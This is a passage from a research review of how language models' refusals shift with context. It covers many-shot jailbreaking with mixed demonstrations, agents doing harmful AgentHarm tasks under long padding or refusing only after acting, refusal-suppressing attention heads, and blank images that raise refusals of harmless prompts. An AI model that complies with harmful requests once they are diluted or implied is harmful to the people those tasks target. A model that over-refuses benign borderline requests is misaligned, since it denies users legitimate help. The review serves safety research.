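That inference is slightly premature, because when the question is short, the first document also accounts for most of the fall in the harmful share. A model that responded in direct proportion to the share would therefore also change most when the first document is added. Adding search also changes the model's instructions, which tell it to look things up and report back. Yu and colleagues suggest that this may shift the model from judging requests to completing them. As with the guards, running the new prompt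 without documents would show how much the instructions matter.

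## Example conversations that mix harmful and harmless answers

*In-context learning* means that a language model picks up a task from its prompt, without further training. If a prompt lists five English words with their French translations and then a sixth English word, the model will usually translate it. A model can pick up behaviour from its prompt in the same way. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed that many models become more likely to answer a harmful question as the prompt gains more demonstrations of an assistant answering such questions. Performance on harmless tasks improves with more demonstrations along the same kind of curve, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), so the increase in harmful answers seems to be ordinary in-context learning.

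Several harmful answers in a conversation make many models more likely to give another, whereas several different hateful passages in a document made some models less likely to translate it. A run of harmful requests might make a person more cautious, but a model trained to predict text has also learned to continue patterns.

What harmless demonstrations do is less obvious. They might teach a model to answer everything, remind it of how an assistant normally behaves, or make no difference. Dai and Patel (2026) tested these possibilities in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*

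### Three hypotheses and a fourth

Each of their demonstrations pairs a question with a helpful answer, and only the question's harmfulness differs. Dai and Patel set out three hypotheses about what determines whether a model then answers a new harmful question:

- **Total count:** only the total number of demonstrations matters, because each one teaches the model to comply.
- **Harmful count:** only the harmful demonstrations matter, because the model already answers harmless questions.
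- **Joint effect:** both numbers matter, and harmless demonstrations may either raise or lower compliance.

A rule based on the harmful share is a special case of the joint effect, which was not tested separately. The table shows how compliance with harmful questions would change under each simple rule.

| What matters | Same total, higher harmful share | Same harmful count, more harmless demonstrations | Same share, more of both |
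|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | no change | rises | rises |
| Harmful count | rises | no change | rises |
| Harmful share | rises | falls | no change |

The four models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), OLMo 3.1 (32 billion), Gemma 4 (31 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 billion). Each received 1,404 harmful test questions from three public benchmarks twice, with different random demonstrations each time, for a total of 2,808 responses per setting.

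Compliance here means any response that WildGuard did not label a refusal, so even a vague or useless answer counts. WildGuard was among the guards that failed on long inputs in *LongGuard*, but here it received only the final question and the response, not the demonstrations. All the test questions were harmful, so the results can't distinguish a model's recognition of harm from its general willingness to answer.

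### The same total with a different mix

Dai and Patel first fixed the total number of demonstrations at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them harmful. If only the total affected compliance, the five compliance rates at each total would differ only by chance.

For Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance rates at every total differed by more than chance would explain, and they generally rose with the harmful share. This rules out the total-count hypothesis for these three models.

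The evidence on GPT-OSS is weaker. Its compliance stayed low throughout, and the result depended on the source of the harmless questions. The rates differed significantly at four of the six totals with ordinary chat requests, at two with harmless questions that look risky, and at none with harmless rewrites of the harmful questions, which kept much the same sentence structure. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish the two kinds of demonstration, but for GPT-OSS some of the difference may come from the style or length of the questions.

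For the other three models, the trends were similar across all three sources. Since the rewrites closely resemble the harmful questions in form, these models must be responding at least partly to what the questions ask for.

### Adding harmless demonstrations

In the next experiment, the number of harmful demonstrations was fixed at 8, 16 or 32 while the number of harmless ones varied. This setup resembles the filler tests on guard models, except that the added text is also an example of how to behave.

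Let P be the probability of compliance, N_h the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b the number of harmless ones. Dai and Patel fitted a *logistic regression*, which models the logarithm of the odds of compliance, P / (1 − P):

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(N_h + 1) + β₂ ln(N_b + 1)

The coefficient β₂ gives the effect of harmless demonstrations when the number of harmful ones is held constant. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, β₂ must be zero.

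| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Odds of compliance after adding 32 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

For Gemma, going from 0 to 32 harmless demonstrations raises ln(N_b + 1) from 0 to about 3.5. Multiplying by −0.201 gives −0.70, and e^(−0.70) is about 0.50, so the odds of compliance roughly halve. If Gemma would otherwise have answered 60% of the harmful questions, it would now answer about 43%. Because of the logarithm, the first five harmless demonstrations have about as much effect as the next 27.

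OLMo's estimate of β₂ isn't significant, but it is precise enough to rule out a large effect. Each model's regression used about 42,000 responses, and OLMo's reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for β₂ of about −0.026 to +0.003. At the lower end of that interval, adding 32 harmless demonstrations would lower OLMo's odds of compliance by 9%, so the harmful-count hypothesis is a good approximation for this model.

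For GPT-OSS, the positive coefficient is statistically significant but has little practical importance. At a compliance rate of 10.3%, multiplying the odds by 1.12 raises that rate by about one percentage point.

These coefficients all come from experiments whose harmless questions were ordinary chat requests. Dai and Patel tested the other two sources only with the total fixed, so it is less certain that risky-looking harmless questions would also lower compliance when added to a fixed number of harmful ones.

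### Does the harmful share decide?

A model's answers could plausibly depend only on the mixture of demonstrations in its prompt. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on simple tasks, such as copying the second or the sixth character of a string, then gave it prompts that mixed demonstrations of two tasks. The probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers roughly matched the mixture. For example, when half the demonstrations came from each task, it gave each answer a probability of about 50%. Large models matched the mixture less well and often favoured one task even when the prompt had 20 demonstrations of each.

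For refusal, the logistic model gives a simple test. If only the share matters, doubling both kinds of demonstration should change nothing. Ignoring the +1 terms, doubling both changes the log-odds by

(β₁ + β₂) × ln 2

This is zero only if the two slopes cancel (β₁ = −β₂). OLMo can pass the test only if harmful demonstrations have almost no effect on it, and GPT-OSS, whose β₂ is positive, can pass only if they lower compliance.

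Dai and Patel don't report β₁, but some of their other figures allow a rough estimate. With 64 demonstrations, Llama's compliance was 23.3% when 16 were harmful and 50.8% when 48 were. Combined with Llama's β₂, these rates give a β₁ of about 1.0, more than five times the 0.178 that a share rule requires. Doubling both kinds of demonstration would then raise Llama's odds of compliance by about 75%.

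The same calculation is inconclusive for Gemma because the paper gives inconsistent compliance rates. In one place, it reports 51.1% and 68.3% for these two mixtures, which makes β₁ about 0.5. Elsewhere, its figures put Gemma's rates between about 56% and 64%, which makes β₁ at most 0.13. A share rule requires a β₁ of 0.20, which lies between the two estimates.

The fixed-total experiment provides another test that doesn't need β₁. Its chi-squared statistic measures how much compliance rates differ across the five shares, compared with what we'd expect by chance. If only the share mattered, each share would have the same compliance rate at every total, so the statistic would stay about the same. The values below follow from the p-values that Dai and Patel report, and anything above about 14 is significant by their standard.

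| Model | 4 demonstrations | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 117 | 294 | 719 | 838 | 911 | 748 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 23 | 61 | 127 | 234 | 285 | 46 |
| Gemma 4 | 206 | 730 | 1,095 | 1,025 | 1,058 | 1,059 |

The statistic rises steeply in all three rows, so the share alone does not determine compliance. Three harmful demonstrations out of four have less effect than 12 out of 16. But for Gemma, the statistic levels off at 16 demonstrations, and the differences after that are small enough to be chance, so Gemma may respond mainly to the share once it has enough demonstrations. The statistic could also stay flat if the compliance rates changed while the spread between them did not.

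OLMo's sharp drop at 128 doesn't appear with the rewritten questions, for which Dai and Patel set a lower length limit. The drop may therefore be due to very long inputs rather than the mixture of harmful and harmless answers.

The many-shot finding is also evidence that refusal doesn't depend only on the proportion of harmful content. When every demonstration is harmful, the proportion stays at 100%, but adding more demonstrations makes compliance more likely. Length alone can't explain this in Llama or Gemma, because adding harmless demonstrations also lengthens the conversation but reduces compliance.

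### What preference optimisation changed

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from different stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could look for the stage at which harmless demonstrations stopped mattering. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on example replies. The second is *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the model to favour the better reply in each pair. The last is reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that pass automatic checks or that another model rates highly.

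| Version of OLMo 3.1 | β₂ | Odds of compliance after adding 32 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | × 1.38 |
| After preference optimisation | −0.011 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |

After supervised fine-tuning, harmless demonstrations made OLMo more willing to answer harmful questions, as if it had learned a general habit of complying. After preference optimisation, this effect disappeared. The coefficients for the two stages differ by about ten times the standard error of the difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but left β₂ almost unchanged.

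In their abstract, Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage that prevents the effect, but elsewhere they say more cautiously that it "coincides with" the change. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the stage introduced new data as well as a new training method. *Olmo 3* reports that the preference data for this version of the model included conversations with several turns, and that one purpose of the stage was to improve how the model handles them. Practice with such conversations could have taught OLMo to judge the latest question on its own, whatever the training method. Training two copies of the model on the same conversations, one by imitation and one by preference optimisation, would help to separate the two explanations.

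A general improvement in safety doesn't seem to be the reason. *Olmo 3* reports that the model's average score on a set of safety tests fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during preference optimisation and finished at 89.5.

It's also unclear whether other models would show the same change, because Dai and Patel had intermediate versions only of OLMo. The result also doesn't mean that preference training removes the effect of harmful demonstrations. Anil and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both lowered the initial probability of a harmful answer, but additional harmful demonstrations still raised it just as fast.

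### The same demonstrations in a different order

Dai and Patel also varied the order of the demonstrations in conversations with 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones. The gap between the highest and lowest compliance rates was about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama, 13 for OLMo, and only one or two for GPT-OSS. Demonstrations near the final question generally had more influence than those further away.

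No rule based only on count, share or length can explain the effect of order, just as none can explain the effect of a harmful passage's position in a document. The main experiments avoided this complication by using a single order, in which adding harmless demonstrations did not move the harmful ones further from the final question. The coefficients may differ for other orders.

The order of demonstrations also affects how models answer harmless questions. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites work in which reordering the demonstrations for reasoning tasks raised or lowered accuracy by about 15%. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, found that models also relied too heavily on the most recent demonstrations.

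### Is the model choosing a persona?

Harmless demonstrations made Llama and Gemma more cautious, and Dai and Patel suggest this is because the demonstrations reinforce the persona of a "helpful and harmless" assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a broader theory behind this idea, in which a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of character and later training refines one of them, the assistant. As evidence, they cite work that found directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy. Examples of a trait in the prompt shifted the activations along the same directions as training did. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

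Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) put a version of the idea into numbers in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat each demonstration as evidence about which persona is speaking:

log-odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b reflects how likely the persona is without demonstrations, N is the number of demonstrations, and γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. With α between 0 and 1, each new demonstration adds less than the one before. The formula predicted how Llama 3.1 would answer yes-or-no questions about its personality, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual probabilities. But every demonstration in a prompt showed the same persona, so the experiment didn't test mixtures.

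Applied strictly, this reasoning leads to the harmful-count hypothesis, which fits OLMo but not Llama or Gemma. Suppose an ordinary assistant answers 99% of harmless questions and 5% of harmful ones, while an unrestricted assistant answers 99% of both. A harmful demonstration is then about 20 times as likely to come from the unrestricted assistant. A harmless one is equally likely to come from either, so it provides no evidence about which assistant is answering and shouldn't affect compliance.

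The persona account can also explain the other two models if the questions, as well as the answers, are evidence of which kind of assistant is replying. Conversations with an unrestricted assistant may contain few harmless questions, so a harmless question would be evidence of an ordinary one. This is plausible, but the account would then fit both a fall in compliance and no change, so it needs an independent way to predict which will happen.

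Attention dilution, a simpler explanation, can't fully explain the drop in compliance. It would weaken the influence of each harmful demonstration in a longer conversation, but this could at most return compliance to its level without demonstrations. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Llama answered 10.5 percentage points fewer harmful questions than with none, so something in the conversation was making it more cautious.

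Llama still learned from the demonstrations. When all the example answers began with "Answer:", it copied that opening in at least 86% of its responses, including with the mixture that lowered compliance, and often did so even when it refused. Gemma often copied an opening phrase when it complied, but almost never when it refused. Dai and Patel infer that refusal in Gemma overrides whatever the model has learned from the demonstrations. A simpler possibility is that Gemma's refusals use stock wording that leaves no room for a new opening.

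Newer commercial models also became more cautious after a harmless exchange. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked nine models for opinions, such as which institution of a given type deserved a particular criticism. In one condition, the models first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. All nine then complied less often with the request for an opinion, and compliance fell by 17.8 percentage points overall. It fell from 29.3% to 10.8% for Claude Opus 5 and from 24.7% to 0.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

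That is a large effect for a single exchange, and the conversation contained no harmful demonstrations for it to dilute. However, most of the refusals were about a lack of grounds for a verdict, not harm. A factual question may have led the models to keep to facts, which wouldn't necessarily make them more cautious about weapons.

Dai and Patel measured only the models' responses, so their study can't show whether a persona changed. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that as the number of harmful demonstrations grew, the model's activations for the final question moved further from the region associated with refusal. The paper interprets this as a temporary change similar to fine-tuning, which does not require a persona. As a defence, it proposes adding one fixed demonstration of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt. After 64 harmful demonstrations,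 this lowers the harmful share only from 100% to 98.5%, so any substantial benefit must come from the added demonstration's content and position.

Researchers could test the persona explanation directly by replacing the harmless conversations with the same amount of ordinary prose. If compliance fell just as much, the assistant's harmless answers would not be the cause. If it fell only with the conversations, researchers could check whether the model's activations had moved towards those of an ordinary assistant.

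## Harmful tasks given to agents with long contexts

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. It receives a task, calls a tool such as a web search or an email program, reads the result and chooses the next step. The results usually stay in the context, so the input can grow to many thousands of tokens while the task takes up only a few sentences. If the task is harmful, its share of the input falls at every step, even though the request hasn't changed.

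Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, wrote 110 openly malicious tasks for agents, each in four versions that differ in how much guidance they give the agent. In one task, the agent has to find a seller of forged passports and order one by email. The tools are simulated, so the agent sends no real email. Each task also has a harmless counterpart, which for the passport task is reporting a lost passport to a consulate.

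AgentHarm's main measure is the *harm score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and records how much of the task the agent completed. Most of the score comes from fixed checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, and partial completion earns partial credit. For a second measure, the refusal rate, a language model checks all the agent's messages for refusals. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a refusal at any point in the run marks the task as refused. An agent can therefore count as having refused after completing half of a task, and it can also fail at a task without refusing any of it.

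Tools can weaken refusal even when the context is short. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused AgentHarm's tasks less often when they had tools available, and less often still when they had to use them. A test of context length should therefore compare an agent with the same agent in a shorter context, not with a chatbot.

### Up to 200,000 tokens of padding

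Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *When Refusals Fail*, using 44 AgentHarm tasks. They used the easiest version of each task, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to call, so that a failure would more likely be due to the context than to the task. They added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. A 150-token task would make up about 13% of the combined text with the shortest padding and less than 0.1% with the longest.

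The padding was random tokens, fiction, text on the task's general topic (mostly from Wikipedia) or descriptions of other AgentHarm tasks, which the agent had to ignore. Some of those other tasks are harmful too, so the last kind of padding can add harmful content to the input.

The table shows results for random padding placed after the task.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
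|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | rises from about 5% to about 40% | falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | falls from about 80% to 10% or 40% | falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | dips slightly, then jumps near the window's limit | falls by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stays very high | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

GPT-5 could not handle 200,000 tokens of padding, so its refusal test stopped at 150,000.

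Grok has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. The abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section puts it at half the starting level, or about 40%. With 44 tasks per run, the difference is about 13 refusals. Refusals fell substantially by either figure, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

Of the four models, only Grok clearly refused less with padding. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, although its refusal rate fell somewhat when Hadeliya and colleagues extended the padding to 800,000 tokens. These results suggest that dilution alone does not determine refusal, because it should then have made all four models refuse less.

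### Losing the task along with the refusal

A model can still translate a document if it overlooks a harmful passage in it. In AgentHarm, however, the harmful text is the task, so an agent that loses track of it can neither refuse it nor carry it out. Agents' performance on the harmless tasks shows how much the padding reduced their ability.

At 200,000 tokens the Grok agent completed no harmless tasks, so most of the harmful tasks that it didn't refuse probably failed too. The range between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens is more informative, because refusals were already declining there while the agent could still complete tasks. Its harm score in that range stayed close to its score without padding, so there is little sign that Grok did more harm as it refused less.

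GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell to about a third of its original level. The rise in refusals cut the proportion of tasks that it attempted from 95% to 60%, a factor of 0.63, and its score on harmless tasks halved. Multiplying the two gives 0.32, so extra refusals and lost ability together roughly account for the fall. (This treats refused tasks as scoring zero and assumes that the harmless score reflects only ability.)

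The extra refusals may have little to do with harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. After 200,000 random tokens, an agent might reply that it can't help because it can't tell what the user wants, and a judge could easily count that as a refusal. Checking whether refusals of the harmless tasks also rose would help test this explanation, because harm can't explain a rise there.

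DeepSeek gives the cleanest comparison because its ability changed little. Between 0 and 50,000 tokens, its refusals fell slightly and its harm score rose, as dilution predicts. But the effect was small. With 44 tasks, a change of five percentage points is only about two tasks.

The kind of padding mattered most for GPT-4.1-nano, whose harm score was highest with fiction, followed by on-topic text, random tokens and other tasks. These scores mainly reflect how well the agent could still work, not how willing it was. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task. The simple softmax account, in which every added token takes attention from the rest, doesn't predict that difference, because the amount of added text is the same in both positions.

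### Refusing after acting

Hadeliya and colleagues define a refusal as *delayed* if the agent calls at least one tool before refusing. A small percentage of refusals were delayed, but that percentage grew in longer contexts, especially for Grok.

A chatbot that stops partway leaves the user with part of an answer, but an agent may already have sent a message or changed a file, and stopping doesn't undo that. In the passport task, refusing after the search still prevents the order, but only if the agent hasn't sent the email yet. A run counts as a refusal either way, so a refusal rate can make an agent look safer than it is.

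Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that long contexts weaken the early detection of harm, so the agent relies on safeguards that take effect later. They also note that the first steps of a harmful task are often harmless on their own. An agent may run a search and then refuse to post the result. This explains why some refusals come late, but not why more of them come late as padding grows.

In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents over many turns, some agents refused a harmful task at first and later completed it. In one analysis of 16 unsafe runs, none failed in the first four turns, and half had failed by turn 11. Some of that delay may be the time it takes to complete a task with several steps.

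The decline is larger in conversations where the user keeps making harmful requests. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B's rate of safe responses fell from 90% to 28% for one opening prompt. This drop can't be attributed to length alone, because the number of harmful requests grew as the conversation got longer.

### Tool results as filler

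An agent's context normally fills with the results of its own work, not with random tokens. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested whether those results dilute a harmful request. They gave 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, harmful requests that combined text with an image. Every model refused less often when it had tools for examining the image, and the mean rate of failure to refuse rose from 32.3% to 38.0%.

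Failures also became more common as the number of tool calls increased. Takehi and colleagues take this as support for dilution, but the model determines how many calls it makes. A model that is already going to refuse doesn't need to zoom in on the picture, so runs with many calls will contain more failures whether or not the calls cause them.

Their second test, which is better, repeated the original request and image after the last tool result. This lowered the failure rate by an average of 7.6%. If that is a relative reduction, it is about 3 percentage points, or half of the increase that tools caused. If it is in percentage points, the reduction is larger than the increase. Takehi and colleagues describe the remedy as partial, which fits the first reading better.

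But repetition can help for reasons unrelated to dilution, as it did with the ordinary questions that Leviathan and colleagues tested. To rule this out, Takehi and colleagues would need to repeat the request in the version without tools.

The failure rate was 34.0% with a working zoom tool and 34.2% with a fake one that returned the original image, so what the tool found made almost no difference. Both tools lengthened the context, so dilution could still be the cause, but a simpler explanation could be that working with tools makes a model more inclined to finish the task.

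Developers report good overall results for models from the second half of 2026. OpenAI says in a safety overview that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests to agents more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. These overall results don't show whether models refuse less often as the context grows.

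### A risky request with a long document

The evidence on chat models without tools covers more cases. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,543 risky requests and paired each with web text on the same topic, averaging 5,424 words. All 16 models they tested gave safe responses less often with the text than without it.

The scoring exaggerates the difference. With a document, Lu and colleagues asked each question twice, once before the text and once after it, and counted a case as safe only if both responses were safe. Without a document, one safe response was enough. Even if the document had no effect, the score with a document would still be the square of the score without one, assuming the two responses were independent.

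| Model | Safe, request alone | Safe, with document | Square of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

Two responses to the same request probably tend to agree, so the correction in the last column is too large. Still, the scoring rule could in principle account for all of Mixtral's drop, but less than a third of Llama's.

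Lu and colleagues then gave four of the models 400 of the requests with equally long contexts made of random words, an unrelated document or the original document. All four models were least safe with the original document, and the other two contexts had similar effects. The request's share of the input is the same in all three conditions, so it can't explain the difference. A relevant document gives a model material for a harmful answer, as the article containing the answer did in the retrieval experiments.

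As Lu and colleagues extended the context to more than 8,000 words, the two Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe in the first 500 words and then hardly changed. Under the softmax formula with the same score advantage as before (d = 3), attention on a 20-word request would fall from about 45% with 500 words of context to 5% with 8,000. Llama's results fit this continuing decline, but GPT-4o's don't. Lu and colleagues added the most relevant paragraphs first, so GPT-4o may have been reacting to the content of those paragraphs.

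### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

Dilution should matter most when a short harmful passage is in a very long input. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. The aim was explicit in some inputs and only implied in others, where the model had to infer it. The table gives the mean percentage of safe responses.

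| Harmful aim | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Implied | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Filler barely affected how safely the models responded to stated harmful aims, even when the aim was a tiny fraction of the text. The main exception was Gemini 3 Flash, whose share of safe responses fell from 100% to 55%. But a response counted as safe unless it fully served the harmful aim, so a model that overlooked the aim would also score well. That probably happened in some cases. When Fu and colleagues tested GPT-oss-20b on harmless aims stated in the same way, it identified 95% of them without filler but only 75% at 64,000 tokens.

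For implied aims, most of the loss came from having to infer the aim, which accounted for 45 points before any filler was present. Filler added another 13 points of loss, 12 of them by 16,000 tokens, whereas a loss from dilution should have kept growing with length.

The harmless versions are stronger evidence against dilution here. GPT-oss-20b worked out 95% to 100% of the implied harmless aims at every length. Over the same range, its average rate of safe responses to implied harmful aims fell from 89% to 48%. If filler had drawn attention away from the relevant text, performance on the harmless versions should have fallen too. Dilution could still be responsible if it weakened the parts of the model that react to harm but not the parts that gather information for the task.

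Fu and colleagues conclude that models often infer the harmful aim and then comply. The models do put the information together, but that doesn't mean they recognise the aim as harmful. In most of its failures at the lowest effort setting, GPT-oss-20b didn't notice the harm. Failures in which its written reasoning never identified the aim as harmful made up 72.7% of all responses, and in another 20.3% it complied despite a warning. At the highest setting, these figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%.

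More reasoning also reduced the effect of length but didn't remove it. With implied aims and low reasoning effort, the larger GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses 72% of the time without filler and 12% at 64,000 tokens. At high effort, the figures were 92% and 63%.

### A refusal signal that drops just before the answer

A model can also detect that a short request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations, then applied it at each token while the model reasoned about a harmful request.

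In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, where fixed formatting closes the reasoning and the answer begins. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

The refusal signal drops at the formatting tokens at the end of the reasoning, which are too few to dilute the thousands of tokens before them. Simple dilution would produce a gradual decline as the reasoning got longer. Yin and colleagues traced the drop in these models to a small set of attention heads that suppress the refusal signal, and switching off a few of them brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

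The length of the reasoning still had some effect. When Yin and colleagues cut it short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. Dilution could contribute to this effect, but so could the model gradually justifying an answer as it reasons.

The classifier may measure harmfulness as well as refusal, because its training examples contrasted refusals of harmful requests with answers to ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode the two separately. The classifier's high score during the reasoning might therefore mean that the model had detected the harm, not that it was about to refuse.

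Running such a classifier on an open model like DeepSeek-V3.1 during padded AgentHarm tasks would help distinguish the two explanations. The signal should already be weak when the agent starts work if dilution is the cause, but should stay strong until just before the agent acts if suppression is.

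## Images that add nothing to a text request

Images can also serve as filler, because many models accept them alongside text. In a *vision-language model*, a vision encoder divides an image into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. Another component converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for text tokens. The language model then processes image and text tokens as a single sequence, so an image takes up context and competes for attention much as extra text does.

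In some models, the number of image tokens depends on the image's size, not its content. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B turns a blank square 256 pixels wide into 64 tokens and one 1,536 pixels wide into 2,304. Adding the small square to a harmful request of 25 tokens would cut the harmful share of the input's tokens from 100% to 28%, and adding the large one instead would cut it to 1%.

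*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to list the steps of the activity shown in an image. All ten refused more often when the image contained harmful text (62% to 100% across models) than when it showed a harmful scene (10% to 93%). Scenes may convey a harmful aim less clearly than words do, which could explain part of the gap.

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) collects images that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. The harmful share of such a set is 0% if you count each image separately and 100% if you count the set as one item.

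### Attaching a blank image

Zhang and colleagues sent models the same text prompts with and without a blank white image. The image was the same for every prompt, so it carried no information about the request. If refusal depended only on the request, adding the image would not affect it, and any systematic change in refusal is a failure of invariance.

They tested three sets of 100 harmless prompts, listed here from least to most sensitive. The neutral set contains ordinary instructions, the borderline set contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and the topic-matched set contains harmless prompts on the same topics as a set of harmful ones. They also tested 100 harmful prompts. The table shows results for four commercial models, first without the image and then with it.

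| Model | Refused, neutral | Refused, borderline | Refused, topic-matched | Harmful answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% | 14% → 13% |

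The borderline prompts in this test covered only deception and harassment, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 prompts from ten categories. Refusal rates rose by 52, 36 and 35 percentage points, with increases in every category for every model. Claude's refusal rate for harmless prompts that seemed to involve deception rose from 7% to 87%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image lowers the threshold for refusing. Neutral prompts are too far from the threshold to be affected, but many borderline ones are now refused. The measures d′ and c support this, if every harmful prompt that didn't produce a harmful answer counts as refused. Adding the image barely changes Claude's d′, from 2.1 to 2.2, but lowers c from 0.1 to −1.5. (This counts Claude's zero harmful answers as half an answer, because d′ would otherwise be infinite.) In GPT-4o mini and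 Flash-Lite, c falls by 0.9 and 0.6, and the changes in d′ are small enough to be due to chance.

A uniform shift fits the neutral prompts less well. If the scores behind the refusals followed a normal distribution, a shift large enough to explain Claude's borderline results would raise its refusals of neutral prompts from 2% to about 29%, but they stayed at 2%. The two neutral refusals may have had nothing to do with harm, in which case the neutral prompts could be much further from the threshold than one would infer from the 2% refusal rate. Or the image may make a model stricter only about sensitive topics. Flash-Lite's rise from 1% to 14% on neutral prompts needs another explanation, perhaps replies saying that the image was empty.

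The extra caution prevents some harm, but if 1% of sensitive requests were harmful, Claude would wrongly refuse about 280 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it avoided.

### Length, colour and the serving software

Adding a blank image to borderline prompts increased refusals. Simple dilution predicts the opposite, because the extra tokens should make the prompts look less risky. To check whether length was responsible, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same prompts with matching amounts of harmless text. The model refused 54% of the prompts when nothing was added.

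| Tokens added | Refused, with text filler | Refused, with a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| about 64 | 47% | 73% |
| about 260 | 50% | 76% |
| about 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

Adding irrelevant text never raised refusals above the starting level, so input length can't explain the image's effect in this model. The same number of irrelevant tokens can evidently have very different effects depending on whether they come from text or an image.

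Other irrelevant properties of the image also affected refusals. Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. Compared with a blank image of the same size, an image of a caption about a mountain landscape raised the refusal rate by 28 points for Claude and 30 for Flash-Lite, but by only one point for GPT-4o mini. A line drawing of a rabbit also increased refusals in all three models.

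Zhang and colleagues raise the objection that people may attach images to risky requests more often than to safe ones, so an attachment could be evidence of risk. Their study can't rule this out, but these comparisons help address the objection, because a sensible response to that evidence shouldn't depend on whether an empty image is black or white.

Telling the models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 percentage points of the increase in refusals. The blank image alone had not affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but adding this instruction raised its refusals from 15% to 47%. Even with no image attached, telling this model that any attached file was a placeholder raised its refusals by 16 points compared with simply telling it to respond to the text.

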